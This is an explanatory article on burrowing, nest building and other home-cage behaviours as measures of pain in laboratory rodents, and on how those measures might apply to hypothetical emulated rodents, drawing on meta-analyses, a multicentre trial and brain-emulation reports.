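# Burrowing, nest building and other home-cage behaviour as signs of pain in emulated rodents

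## Why pain researchers watch undisturbed rodents, and what an emulated rodent would be

Laboratory rats and mice ordinarily burrow, build nests, groom and run on wheels. They often do less of this when they are in pain, and pain researchers record the decline because it can reveal pain that no experimenter has provoked. Researchers do much of this recording in the home cage, where the animal lives, rather than in a test arena.

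The same measures could one day matter for rodents that exist only in software. Whole brain emulation tries to copy a brain's workings into a computer closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would, for the same internal reasons. Mice are among the animals that developers hope to copy. Nobody knows whether a copied mouse could suffer, and like a living mouse, it couldn't describe any pain it felt.

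### Evoked tests and what they miss

Pain research on animals starts by distinguishing nociception from pain, as Deuis, Dvorakova and Vetter (2017) explain in *Methods Used to Evaluate Pain Behaviors in Rodents*. Nociception is the response of nerves to a stimulus that damages or could damage tissue. Pain is the unpleasant experience that may follow once the brain has processed the nerves' signals. Researchers can measure nociception in a rat, but they have to infer pain from the rat's behaviour.

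Researchers most often infer pain from an evoked test, which applies a stimulus and records the withdrawal. In the manual von Frey test, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse in a small cage with a mesh floor and presses a thin filament up through the mesh against the sole of a hind paw until the filament buckles, which it does at a known force. A brisk withdrawal, a lick or a shake of the paw counts as a response. In one common version, the experimenter moves to a softer filament after each response and a stiffer one when the animal doesn't respond, then uses the sequence to calculate the force that would draw a response half the time. An animal that pulls away from a touch it used to ignore has allodynia, a painful response to a harmless stimulus.

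The test is a reasonable measure of heightened sensitivity, but chronic pain in people involves more than that. Patients describe aching, burning or shooting pain with no identifiable trigger, which clinicians call spontaneous pain. Some patients have also lost sensation. An animal with a numb but painful paw might react less to a filament pressed on that paw than it did before the injury, so the experimenter would record it as seeming better off.

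Zhang, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of studies in which burrowing behaviour was assessed*, list further problems with paw-withdrawal tests. Rodents are prey animals and may hide signs of weakness while a person handles or prods them. They can also learn that pulling the paw away early ends the prodding. In drug trials, sedation can be mistaken for pain relief, because a sedated rat withdraws its paw late whether or not the drug has relieved any pain. Even a carefully measured withdrawal threshold gives very little information about how the animal is doing for the rest of the day.

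### Behaviour that pain suppresses

Pain-depressed behaviour is normal behaviour that becomes rarer or weaker when an animal is in pain. Comparable human behaviours are what clinicians call "activities of daily living", such as washing, dressing and cooking, which people with chronic pain often struggle to keep up. Zhang and colleagues make this comparison for burrowing, which laboratory rodents do spontaneously and seem to find rewarding in itself.

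Measuring behaviour that pain suppresses helps drug studies distinguish pain relief from sedation. In evoked tests, pain increases a rat's responses and sedation reduces them, so a drug that only makes the rat drowsy can look like a painkiller. Pain and sedation both reduce digging, so a drug that restores an injured rat's usual digging is unlikely to have worked by sedating it. However, a drug that relieves pain might not restore digging if it also sedates the rat.

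The weakness is that many things besides pain make an animal do less. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stress and illness can both reduce burrowing. Their remedy is to show that a procedure known to cause pain produces the decline, and then that a known painkiller reverses it. This standard is fairly demanding, and meeting it supports conclusions only about animals, procedures and surroundings like those tested.

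The word "spontaneous" raises a smaller difficulty. Deuis and colleagues point out that apparently spontaneous pain in a patient could be allodynia set off by an unnoticed stimulus. The same uncertainty applies to a rat with an inflamed paw in its cage, because walking and digging both put pressure on the paw. Reduced digging may reflect a constant ache or pain that comes only with movement, and the measure alone can't distinguish them. Either way, the animal is in pain without an experimenter applying a stimulus, which is what researchers want to know.

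### Two kinds of injury and one unit of measurement

Experiments on pain-depressed behaviour need an animal that is in pain for days or weeks, and researchers commonly produce that pain in one of two ways. The first is to inject a paw or joint with complete Freund's adjuvant (CFA), a suspension of killed mycobacteria in oil that provokes a strong immune reaction. This is a standard model of inflammatory pain, and it leaves the tissue swollen and tender for days. The second is the nerve-injury model, in which a surgeon damages a nerve, usually the sciatic nerve or its branches, to cause lasting neuropathic pain. In spared nerve injury, a version of this model, the surgeon cuts two branches that serve the lower leg and foot and leaves the third, the sural nerve, intact. The strip of skin it supplies then becomes the most sensitive part of the paw.

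Laboratories measure the consequences in different units. One weighs gravel, another times how long an animal digs, and a mouse moves far less material than a rat in any case. To combine such results, reviewers use the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

SMD = (mean of injured group − mean of control group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

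In an invented example, ten healthy rats move an average of 1,000 g of gravel, and ten rats with an inflamed paw move an average of 700 g. The standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ, is 300 g in each group. The SMD is (700 − 1,000) ÷ 300, or −1.0. In the same example, another laboratory finds an average of 120 g in healthy mice and 90 g in injured ones, with a standard deviation of 30 g in each group. The difference is 30 g in mice and 300 g in rats, but the SMD is again −1.0. If the amount of gravel moved follows a bell curve, an SMD of −1.0 means that about 84% of healthy animals move more gravel than the average injured one.

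Zhang and colleagues use a version called Hedges' *g*, which shrinks the figure slightly because it tends to be exaggerated in small groups. With ten animals per group, −1.0 becomes about −0.96. They then average the results across experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

A larger standardised mean difference (SMD) doesn't necessarily mean worse pain. The SMD measures a change relative to the spread among individuals, which depends partly on how the experimenters chose their animals. If they first exclude every rat that digs poorly, the remaining rats resemble one another more, the standard deviation falls, and the same 300 g drop in the amount burrowed gives a larger SMD.

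### What would count as an emulated rodent

The usual definition of an emulation goes back to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of the original given the same inputs, by whatever means. An emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up, because nothing in it corresponds to the writer's memory.

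An emulated rodent is a hypothetical simulation that copies a particular rodent's brain closely enough for the same internal causes to produce the same behaviour. Virtual rodents, which already exist, are simulated rodent bodies driven by controllers that engineers trained or designed. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) review models of this general kind across many species and note that the artificial networks in them often lack biologically realistic wiring and physiology.

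A decline in behaviour could mean different things in a trained virtual rat and an emulated one. If engineers reward a virtual rat for moving gravel, it moves gravel because of the reward, and when it stops they should look for a fault in the training or the controller. An emulated rat would dig for the same reasons as the original rat. If pain suppressed digging in the original, and the copy includes the mechanisms responsible, pain should suppress digging in the copy too.

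The mechanisms behind pain and motivation may be among the last parts of a rodent brain to be emulated. Both depend heavily on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond, including the brain's own opioids. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models largely omit neuromodulation, and that researchers have sensors for only a small part of the several hundred peptides identified in the mouse brain. An emulation without opioid signalling might well walk and forage convincingly while its digging had no reliable relation to pain.

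An emulated brain also needs a body and surroundings to act in. Wang-Chen and Ramdya describe behaviour as the product of two loops, one between the nervous system and the body and one between the body and its surroundings, and argue that studying any one part alone gives an incomplete picture. An emulated or virtual rodent's surroundings are its virtual habitat, which consists of simulated surfaces, objects, materials, light and temperature.

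### Why its developers would need to watch it

In a later paper, *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg holds that the moral status of animal emulations is uncertain. He proposes a principle of analogy, quoted by BioEdge, which is to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. In an example quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, then pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail shows the same cruel impulse.

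Sandberg's rule is for acting under uncertainty and doesn't imply that emulated mice feel anything. Animal research already works on a similar presumption. Deuis and colleagues are strict about calling any rodent reaction "pain", but they still hold that researchers must assume animals can feel pain and distress unless there is evidence to the contrary. One could object that a living mouse shares our biology and evolutionary history, while a program shares only a pattern of causes. Whether that pattern is enough is a dispute in the philosophy of mind that digging tests won't settle. But behaviour could show that the emulated mouse is in the state researchers would treat as pain or distress in a living mouse, which, under Sandberg's rule, would be sufficient reason to act.

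According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a*, he also suggested that virtual mice should get virtual painkillers and a good quality of life. A virtual painkiller would also help test for pain. If an emulated mouse stopped digging and a simulated dose of morphine brought the digging back, its developers would have half of the evidence that Zhang and colleagues ask for in living rodents.

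Watching behaviour is useful even though the developers of an emulation could read the state of every neuron in it, because those readings are hard to interpret. No method yet records every neuron in a living mouse's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the depth limit for imaging single cells at roughly 1 to 1.5 mm, which leaves the deeper structures out of view. Developers would therefore have a complete record of the emulation but only partial recordings from living animals to compare it with. Comparison data do exist for digging, nesting and running.

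Evoked tests would transfer less well. Pulling a paw away from a sharp touch is largely a spinal reflex, and an emulation of a mouse's brain alone would leave out the spinal cord's estimated 8 million neurons. It would need an engineered substitute for the cord, and a withdrawal test would partly measure that substitute. The experimenter also has to know where to press. An emulated animal might be in distress without a simulated wound, for instance because its body model was sending the brain signals that no real body would send. Observers could detect such distress from a general decline in daily activity, although they couldn't identify the cause from the decline alone.

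### How far brain emulation has come

No one has emulated a rodent or is close to doing so. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on the mouse as still at the proof-of-concept stage. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece whose wiring researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, roughly 0.2% of the brain's volume. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and researchers have checked only a small fraction of them by hand. The shortage of data, especially recordings and wiring maps from the same animal, is a bigger obstacle than computing speed.

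In late 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a larger simulation, a model of the whole mouse cortex, on the supercomputer Fugaku. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that it had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. The model covers only the cortex and does not include an animal that could dig or stop digging.

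In the boldest claim so far, the San Francisco company Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it had connected an emulation of a complete fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a* reported that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Other researchers objected almost at once. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached the wiring of a nematode worm to a simulated fly body and, with enough machine learning between the two, got the body to walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes Eon's own head of engineering, Philip Shiu, as saying that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

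Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that if the body model already contains routines for walking and grooming, the brain model need only switch them on, and almost any signal will produce something that looks like behaviour. A simple environment adds to the problem because it may leave only one thing to do at each moment. The same criticism applies to home-cage measures. A simulated mouse with a ready-made digging routine would dig convincingly, but the amount it dug might have nothing to do with its state.

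The newest rodent claim dates from December 2026. A startup called Exin connected Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 to one living mouse for three nights, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026). The AI chose images and sounds, predicted the mouse's response, compared the prediction with the mouse's brain signals, muscle signals and movements, and updated its model. It did this 2,185 times on the third night. The company calls the result a digital twin. In the 2008 roadmap's terms, it is an attempt at simulation, because the AI fitted the model to the mouse's responses and did not copy its brain. The claim rests on one mouse, and no peer-reviewed paper has appeared.

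A real emulation could therefore be many years off, though estimates of how long it would take to map a mouse brain's wiring have fallen. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, contrasts a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years with a newer one of about five years and $100 million. An emulation would need more than a wiring map.

### Something to do less of

The habitat is a separate problem. Sandberg raised the possibility that simulated worlds would be too boring for the minds inside them, Gizmodo reported. A bare world would also make distress harder to detect. On a hard, flat simulated floor, a mouse digs up nothing whether it is well or in agony. Researchers call this a floor effect, meaning that the measure can't show a decline because the behaviour was already near zero. A thin scattering of gravel may hardly help, since a rat that moves 20 g when healthy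 can show a drop of at most 20 g, which ordinary day-to-day variation could easily hide.

Rodents need a reason to dig or build nests as well as the materials. A mouse in a warm habitat may have nesting fibres but little reason to use them, and pain can't much reduce digging in an animal that rarely dug. A decline in digging can indicate pain only if the animal was able to dig and wanted to. How much a virtual habitat must provide to meet that condition depends on what healthy rodents do when they have the chance, and on how reliably pain reduces that behaviour.

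## Burrowing: gravel moved out of a tube

The standard burrowing test measures how much loose material, called substrate, a rat moves out of a tube in an hour. *Cross-centre replication of suppressed burrowing behaviour as an ethologically relevant pain outcome* (Wodarski, Delaney and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that eight laboratories used in a joint trial. A plastic or steel tube, 32 cm long and 10 cm wide, lies in an otherwise empty cage with its open end raised 6 cm off the floor. The tube holds 2.5 kg of substrate, and most of the laboratories used gravel with stones a few millimetres across.

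The rats first practise in pairs, spending an hour or two in the cage with a full tube on two or three days. If a pair digs poorly, the experimenters swap one rat for a rat from a pair that digs well, because company seems to encourage digging. Each rat then has one to three 60-minute sessions alone. The experimenters weigh the tube before and after each session, and the difference is the amount burrowed. These solo sessions give the rat's baseline, the amount it digs before any injury.

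The experimenters then divide the rats into groups with similar average baselines. They anaesthetise the rats and inject some of them in one hind paw with CFA, the adjuvant that inflames tissue for days. Control rats get an injection without the active ingredient, or no injection. The experimenters return the rats to the tube 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10 days later. The main result is how much each rat's digging has changed from its baseline.

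Deacon and colleagues introduced the burrowing test in 2001 in work on prion disease, which destroys brain tissue, and Deacon later published a protocol for using it to detect behavioural dysfunction in general. In 2010 Jirkof and colleagues applied it to pain in mice that had just had a laparotomy, an operation that opens the abdomen. They also recorded how long the mice took to start digging and how long they kept digging. In 2012 Andrews and colleagues reported that a damaged nerve or an inflamed paw reduced how much rats dug.

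The burrowing test also detects a failing brain, so it isn't specific to pain. If an emulated rodent burrowed less, an error in the copied brain would be an obvious alternative explanation.

### The trial in eight laboratories

Most animal experiments on pain are run in only one laboratory, and other laboratories often fail to reproduce them. Wodarski and colleagues therefore had eight centres in four countries follow the same basic protocol. The centres ran 11 experiments on 249 male rats, of which 104 received CFA, 96 received a control injection and 49 received nothing. The centres sent their data to one place, and a company that had taken no part in the experiments did the statistical analysis.

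At baseline, healthy rats moved an average of 1,113 g of gravel in an hour (95% confidence interval 1,041 to 1,185 g), but individual rats moved anywhere from none to 2,286 g, nearly all the gravel in the tube. A day after CFA injection, rats moved an average of 374 g less than at baseline (269 to 479 g), a drop of about a third. The drop was largest on that first day and shrank over the next ten days.

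Seven of the 11 experiments found a statistically significant reduction after a day, compared with control rats. Small groups may be a large part of why the other four did not. The centres had planned their group sizes from a pilot experiment in which inflamed and healthy rats differed by 952 g, with a standard deviation of 549 g. That is an SMD of about 1.7, large enough to detect with seven rats per group, but many of the trial's effects were smaller.

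Imperial College London ran two experiments with even smaller groups, of four rats each. On the first test day of one experiment, rats that had received no injection dug out 670 g less gravel than at baseline, while rats with inflamed paws dug out 736 g less. Four animals are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the result shows that digging can fall steeply in untreated rats.

Forty-nine of the 249 rats, about a fifth, dug less than 500 g at baseline. When Wodarski and colleagues excluded these rats, the average drop after CFA grew from 374 g to 498 g. A floor effect would produce this pattern, since a rat that hardly digs at baseline can't dig much less after CFA. They still advise against excluding poor diggers, because the overall pattern was the same either way and exclusions can bias small experiments. That advice is sensible for comparing groups, but the test would have been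 of little use for judging the state of individual animals in about a fifth of these rats.

The test cages were much barer than the home cages. The rats lived in groups, with bedding and extras such as nesting material or cardboard tubes. For the test, each rat was alone in a cage without bedding, because bedding would have made the gravel harder to clean. The floor was bare in three experiments and covered with paper towels in the other eight. Most laboratories also removed food and water so that the rats had nothing else to do. All testing took place in the light phase, when rats normally rest.

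Even so, the average rat moved more than a kilogram of gravel. One well-filled tube might therefore be enough to get a usable baseline in a virtual habitat, without a landscape of soil, although simulating even a tube of gravel stone by stone would take a lot of computation. But these rats had practised beforehand and had only visited the bare cage, so their results don't show how much a rat would dig if it had lived there all its life. The bareness may even have encouraged digging, because the tube was the only shelter in the cage.

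Wodarski and colleagues also looked at the effects of local differences in procedure, but didn't test them statistically. The drop in burrowing after CFA seemed larger when the material was finer and when the tube held more of it. The evidence for both is thin, since only one centre used sand and only one experiment used 2 kg of gravel instead of 2.5 kg, because of a weighing error. Still, it makes sense that the amount would matter, because a rat able to move 2.3 kg can move only 2 kg if that is all the tube holds, and part of any later decline would go unrecorded.

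Some experimenters may also have been able to guess which rats had received CFA. In ten of the 11 experiments, the person measuring burrowing was not told which group each rat was in, but in seven of those a swollen paw could have revealed it. This probably biased the results less than it would have in a filament test, because weighing gravel requires less judgement than deciding whether a paw twitched. A larger limitation is that the trial did not include a painkiller, so it shows that an inflamed paw reduces burrowing but not that pain is the reason.

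### What the pooled experiments add

The review by Zhang and colleagues covers many more experiments, including some with painkillers. They pooled 33 comparisons of rats with inflamed tissue or damaged nerves against control rats and found an SMD of −1.39 (95% confidence interval −1.78 to −1.01). If the amount rats dig follows a bell curve, about 92% of healthy rats dig more than the average injured rat. Inflammation had a somewhat larger effect than nerve injury (−1.53 against −1.16), but chance could explain the difference.

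This estimate isn't independent of the multicentre trial, because Zhang and colleagues included the trial's results and counted each laboratory separately. It probably also overstates the effect a little. Where an experiment measured digging on several days, the reviewers used the day with the largest effect, so the pooled figure describes the deficit at its worst, and some of those worst days will have been partly luck. Poor experimental practice seems to matter less, since removing the experiments with a high risk of bias changed the SMD only to −1.34. For most experiments, however, the published descriptions were too sparse for the reviewers to judge the risk.

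The results also varied more than chance would explain, and Zhang and colleagues attribute about 65% of the variation to real differences between the experiments. The rats' strain seemed to account for some of it. Sprague-Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain, showed a large deficit (−1.78), while the pooled results for Wistar rats weren't statistically significant. Wodarski and colleagues saw no such difference in their trial, so the difference may come from something else that varied between the experiments.

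The type of substrate did not explain how large the deficit was (P = 0.66). However, nearly all the rat experiments used gravel or sand, and only two used food pellets, which rats don't readily dig. The evidence therefore suggests that either gravel or sand would work in a virtual habitat for rats, but it doesn't show that every loose material would.

Painkillers, however, restored digging more in experiments with gravel than in those with sand (P < 0.0001). It is hard to see why the substrate would change how well a painkiller works, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the two sets of experiments also differed in their drugs, injuries and strains. Any of these might explain the difference.

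The evidence for mice is weaker. The review found only 22 comparisons between injured and healthy mice, spread over ten kinds of painful condition, and the reviewers had decided in advance not to pool fewer than ten comparisons of a kind. They concluded that it is still unclear whether burrowing is a suitable measure of pain in mice. Among rodents, brain-emulation projects mostly hope to copy the mouse, so the best evidence for the test comes from a species less relevant to them.

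### How many animals the test needs

The SMD determines how many rats an experiment needs. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ SMD² ≈ 15.7 ÷ SMD²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. At the pooled SMD of 1.39, ignoring its sign, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 1.93, or 8.1 rats per group. At 1.01, the weaker end of the confidence interval, it gives 15.7 ÷ 1.02, or 15.4. The formula treats the standard deviation as known, but experimenters have to estimate it from the same few rats. Allowing for that raises the numbers to 10 and 17 per group.

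A laboratory using 10 rats per group would detect a true effect of 1.01 only a little more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues plan cautiously in their own example, which covers only rats injected with CFA. The pooled effect was −1.62, but they planned for the weaker end of its interval, −1.18, and arrived at 13 rats per group.

The test is much weaker for judging a single animal, which is often what the developers of an emulated rat would want to do. The healthy and injured averages are 1.39 standard deviations apart, so a cut-off halfway between them would misclassify about 24% of healthy rats and about 24% of injured ones. Comparing the animal with its own baseline should help, because much of the variation is between good diggers and poor ones. But the uninjected rats at Imperial College also fell well below their own baselines.

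### Lowering digging and restoring it

Zhang and colleagues link a decline in a behaviour to pain only if a painful condition lowers the behaviour and a known painkiller restores it. Both results are needed because a decline could come from fear or a weakened leg, and a rise after a drug could simply mean that the drug makes animals more active. If an injury lowers digging and a painkiller restores it, pain becomes the most likely explanation.

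If a painkiller restores burrowing, that is evidence of pain only if the experimenters also test the drug on healthy animals. Shepherd, Cloud and colleagues (2018) did this in *Deficits in Burrowing Behaviors Are Associated With Mouse Models of Neuropathic but Not Inflammatory Pain*. Mice burrowed less after a spared nerve injury operation. An hour after an injection of gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, they burrowed as much as uninjured mice. Salt water didn't have this effect. Gabapentin didn't change how much uninjured mice burrowed, so it wasn't acting as a general stimulant or sedating the mice enough to interfere with the test.

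Across all the rat experiments, the evidence for restoration is weaker than the evidence for the decline. Zhang and colleagues pooled 69 comparisons of treated and untreated rats for three classes of painkiller and found an SMD of 0.58 (0.34 to 0.82). That is roughly 40% of the size of the deficit, although the two figures come from different sets of experiments. The drugs varied a good deal:

| Treatment | Effect on digging in rats with a painful condition: SMD (95% confidence interval) |
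|---|---|
| Pregabalin | 1.01 (0.53 to 1.50) |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as ibuprofen | 0.79 (0.48 to 1.11) |
| Morphine | 0.64 (0.36 to 0.93) |
| Gabapentin | 0.13 (−0.43 to 0.69) |

Tramadol, a weaker opioid than morphine, did not restore digging either. This may be partly because painkillers have other effects. Opioids reduced digging in healthy rats (SMD −0.45), as did high doses of gabapentin. Only 5 of the 25 drug studies that Zhang and colleagues examined had first tested for a dose that did not affect digging in healthy animals.

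Morphine increased the rats' burrowing even though the drug itself tends to reduce digging, which is good evidence that pain had been suppressing it. Tramadol's failure to increase burrowing is only weak evidence that the rats weren't in pain, because the drug's own effect on digging could have hidden any pain relief. Tests of a simulated painkiller in an emulated rodent would have the same problem, so the developers would need to try the dose on a healthy copy first.

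Success with an anti-inflammatory drug is harder to interpret. Ibuprofen relieves pain partly by reducing inflammation, so an inflamed rat might dig more because its paw is less swollen or because it feels less ill. Comparing drugs helps somewhat. Wodarski and colleagues found that ibuprofen restored digging in rats injected with CFA, but gabapentin did not. Gabapentin did restore digging in Shepherd and colleagues' mice with nerve injuries. In people, gabapentin also works for nerve pain and has little proven effect on inflammatory pain, so the burrowing test seems to reflect at least some of the differences that doctors see in patients.

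Anxiety is another possible reason that rats in pain dig less. Researchers inflamed the paws of male and female rats and gave some of them chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug related to Valium. If anxiety had stopped the rats digging, the drug should have made them start again. It didn't in either sex, but morphine and the anti-inflammatory drug ketoprofen both increased digging. This counts against anxiety as the main cause but doesn't quite rule it out, because chlordiazepoxide is also a sedative, and it reduced digging further in males with inflamed paws.

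The published drug experiments may also not be a fair sample, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to reach a journal than those that find nothing. Reviewers check for this publication bias by plotting each result against the size of the experiment. Without the bias, the small experiments should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. The trim-and-fill method estimates which experiments are missing from the thinner side, adds them and recalculates the average.

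Zhang and colleagues found no sign of missing experiments on the decline in digging. For the drugs, trim-and-fill added 33 experiments to the 107 in the combined rat and mouse data, which reduced the average effect from 0.51 to 0.03, or practically nothing. They found no asymmetry in the drug data with a second statistical test. They suspect the correction is wrong because most of the added experiments would have had statistically significant results, and such experiments aren't usually missing.

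Their argument is reasonable but not entirely reassuring. The added results would have been significant, but they would have shown treated animals digging less, and a laboratory or drug company might well leave such an unwelcome result unpublished. The average size of the drug effect is therefore uncertain, but individual experiments with proper controls, such as the one with gabapentin in mice, don't depend on it.

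Wodarski and colleagues propose a harder test of burrowing, using several experimental drugs that reduced paw withdrawal in rodents but failed to relieve pain in patients. If burrowing measures something closer to what patients complain of, these drugs should fail to restore it. If they do restore it, burrowing would share one of the main faults of the evoked tests.

### Why injured rats differ so much

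The most common complaint about burrowing is that the results vary too much. In *Comparison of Burrowing and Stimuli-Evoked Pain Behaviors as End-Points in Rat Models*, Muralidharan, Kuo and colleagues (2016) compared burrowing with evoked tests in the same animals. They inflamed one hind paw in some rats and tied loose threads around the sciatic nerve in others. Burrowing fell by 30–50% on average, but the drop varied markedly between batches of rats, while sensitivity to pressure on the paw changed by about the same amount in every batch.

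This happened even though Muralidharan and colleagues had selected good diggers. Before the experiment, they removed 20 of their 76 rats for repeatedly digging 450 g or less in training. They concluded that burrowing experiments need larger groups than evoked tests do, and that the larger groups are justified if the results better predict what will work in patients.

Some of the variation may reflect real differences between injured rats. In their experiments the batches of control rats dug similar amounts, and only the injured batches differed. Wodarski and colleagues saw the same pattern across laboratories. Perhaps the same injury hurts some rats more than others, or interferes more with what they want to do. People with similar injuries also report very different amounts of pain. Neither set of experiments can show that this is the explanation, but if it is, a more uniform measure would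 miss these differences.

Comparisons of burrowing with filament tests have given mixed results. Across 12 comparisons in animals with nerve injuries, Zhang and colleagues found that the change in filament sensitivity accounted for only 14% of the variation in the burrowing deficit. Muralidharan and colleagues found no significant relationship in individual rats with nerve injuries, and in rats with inflamed paws they found one on only one test day. Shepherd and colleagues found a strong relationship in mice six days after nerve injury. The most sensitive mice dug the least, with a correlation of −0.85 in males and −0.90 in females, although the groups contained only 12 and 8 mice.

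Muralidharan and colleagues take the weak correlation in rats as a sign that lasting pain had reduced the animals' motivation to dig, and that they weren't just sparing a sore paw. But a filament measures the response to a light touch, which may be a poor guide to how much it hurts to brace a paw against gravel. Jirkof and colleagues' mice offer some support for the motivation explanation, because they had an abdominal wound and healthy legs, although digging also uses the abdominal muscles. The weak correlation is equally consistent with burrowing reflecting a different aspect of pain and with burrowing simply being a noisy measure. Only the drug experiments help to distinguish between these explanations.

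### Mice that kept digging

Shepherd and colleagues used a shorter test designed for mice. They filled a 12.5 cm tube with 50 g of the corncob bedding used in the mice's home cages and gave each mouse 15 minutes. Healthy mice removed about 90% of the bedding from a red tube, but only about 45% from a transparent tube with the lights on. Turning off the lights largely removed this difference. Mice see red light poorly, so the inside of a red tube looks dark to them, and these mice apparently dug partly to get a dark place to sit. A virtual habitat with light but no shade, or with plenty of other hiding places, might weaken that motive.

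Mice with nerve injuries dug less, as already described, but mice with a CFA-inflamed paw did not. Neither did mice given repeated doses of nitroglycerin, which produces migraine-like symptoms. Both treatments made the mice more sensitive to touch, but if the mice were in pain, the burrowing test did not detect it.

Shepherd and colleagues suggest several reasons. Burrowing may be less sensitive to pain in mice than in rats. The dose of CFA was also smaller, at 10 µg compared with 100–150 µg in rats, but a mouse weighs roughly a tenth as much as a rat, so this explanation isn't very convincing. A third possibility, which the data give some support, is that loose bedding takes too little effort to move. Healthy mice had emptied most of the tube by 15 minutes and had removed hardly any more after an hour, so a slightly slower mouse could still have finished in time. A heavier material or a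 fuller tube might have revealed a difference. This suggests that in a virtual habitat, digging has to take the animal some effort and the material mustn't run out.

The frequency of testing also affected the results. When Shepherd and colleagues tested the nerve-injured mice every day, their digging returned to normal by about the tenth day after surgery, even though their paws were still abnormally sensitive. In a second group, tested only every five days, the deficit lasted for the full 25 days of the experiment. The mice tested daily may have got used to the situation or learned to dig without putting weight on the affected paw, or exercise may have dulled their pain.

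This is a problem for continuous monitoring. An emulated mouse with gravel always within reach would get even more practice than the mice in the daily tests, so its burrowing might recover while it was still in pain. Its developers would then wrongly conclude that the pain had ended.

### Males, females and other kinds of pain

Most of what researchers know about burrowing comes from male animals. In Zhang and colleagues' review, 94% of the comparisons between injured and healthy rats used only males. The chlordiazepoxide experiment, one of the exceptions, found that female rats were keener to dig. A day after CFA, inflammation in one hind paw had stopped nearly all the males from digging, but the researchers had to inflame both paws to stop the females.

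The females were not necessarily in less pain. An animal digs when its motivation to dig outweighs the effort and pain of digging, so a strongly motivated animal may keep digging through pain that would stop another. The rats in the same experiment didn't need any training, which removes one practical objection to the test.

Sex made less difference in mice. Shepherd and colleagues found no significant difference in burrowing between males and females overall, although they did find one in an analysis comparing different times of day. The deficit after nerve injury was slightly larger in females and lasted about a day longer.

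The test has since spread to conditions other than injured paws and nerves. *WERF Endometriosis Phenome and Biobanking Harmonisation Project for Experimental Models in Endometriosis Research* (Dodds, Fattori and colleagues, 2025) sets out an international working group's standard procedures for measuring pain in rodents with endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Burrowing is one of the procedures, but researchers have seen a decline in burrowing in only one type of mouse model, where the disease is surgically induced, and only after about 15 days. Each animal also needs a baseline test, and some pairs may need rearranging during training. The group recommends measuring several kinds of behaviour, once researchers have validated them, rather than relying on one.

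## Nest building: nest scores and the time-to-integrate test

Most of the evidence on nest building comes from mice, whereas most of that on burrowing comes from rats. A mouse collects loose material, carries it in its mouth to where it sleeps and shreds any that is too coarse. It then arranges the material around its body and pushes it up into walls, which sometimes close over its head. Nests keep wild mice warm, hide them from predators and protect their young. Laboratory mice of both sexes still build them, and will work to get nesting material.

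Nest building is useful for detecting pain partly because a mouse can put it off. At ordinary room temperatures, a mouse can skip a night's building with little harm, but it can't go long without food or water. Pain should therefore disrupt nest building before it disrupts eating.

### Scoring a nest

Researchers usually give mice either a square of pressed cotton, sold as a Nestlet, or long strips of crinkled paper to build nests with. Deacon devised the usual 1-to-5 score for cotton nests. Crinkled-paper nests have a separate scale, from 0 to 5.

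| Score | Pressed cotton | Crinkled paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Material untouched |
| 1 | More than 90% of the cotton still intact | Material moved, but no clear nest site |
| 2 | 50–90% intact | A flat nest |
| 3 | Less than 50% intact, but no identifiable nest | A shallow cup, with walls less than half the height of a dome that would cover the mouse |
| 4 | More than 90% torn up, in a nest with low walls | Walls about half the height of that dome |
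| 5 | More than 90% torn up, in a nest with high walls | Walls more than half the height of the dome, sometimes closing over the top |

The two scales measure different parts of nest building. A mouse can't score above 3 on the cotton scale without shredding nearly all the cotton, so a mouse with a sore jaw might score badly however much it wanted a nest. Paper strips need little or no shredding, so the paper scale mostly measures gathering and arranging. The observer scores each of the nest's four sides on the paper scale and takes the average.

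Both scores depend on an observer's judgement. Garner, Marshall and colleagues (2021) avoided this in *Effects of Ketoprofen and Morphine on Pain-Related Depression of Nestlet Shredding*. They hung a 5 cm square of cotton from the lid of each mouse's home cage and weighed how much the mouse pulled off to build with. In a virtual habitat, software could measure the fraction of cotton torn off and the height of the nest walls directly.

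A nest also lasts, so a mouse that builds a good nest on Monday and is injured on Tuesday may still have a good-looking nest on Wednesday. To find out how the animal is currently doing, researchers have to give it fresh material and score what it builds.

### Nests after surgery

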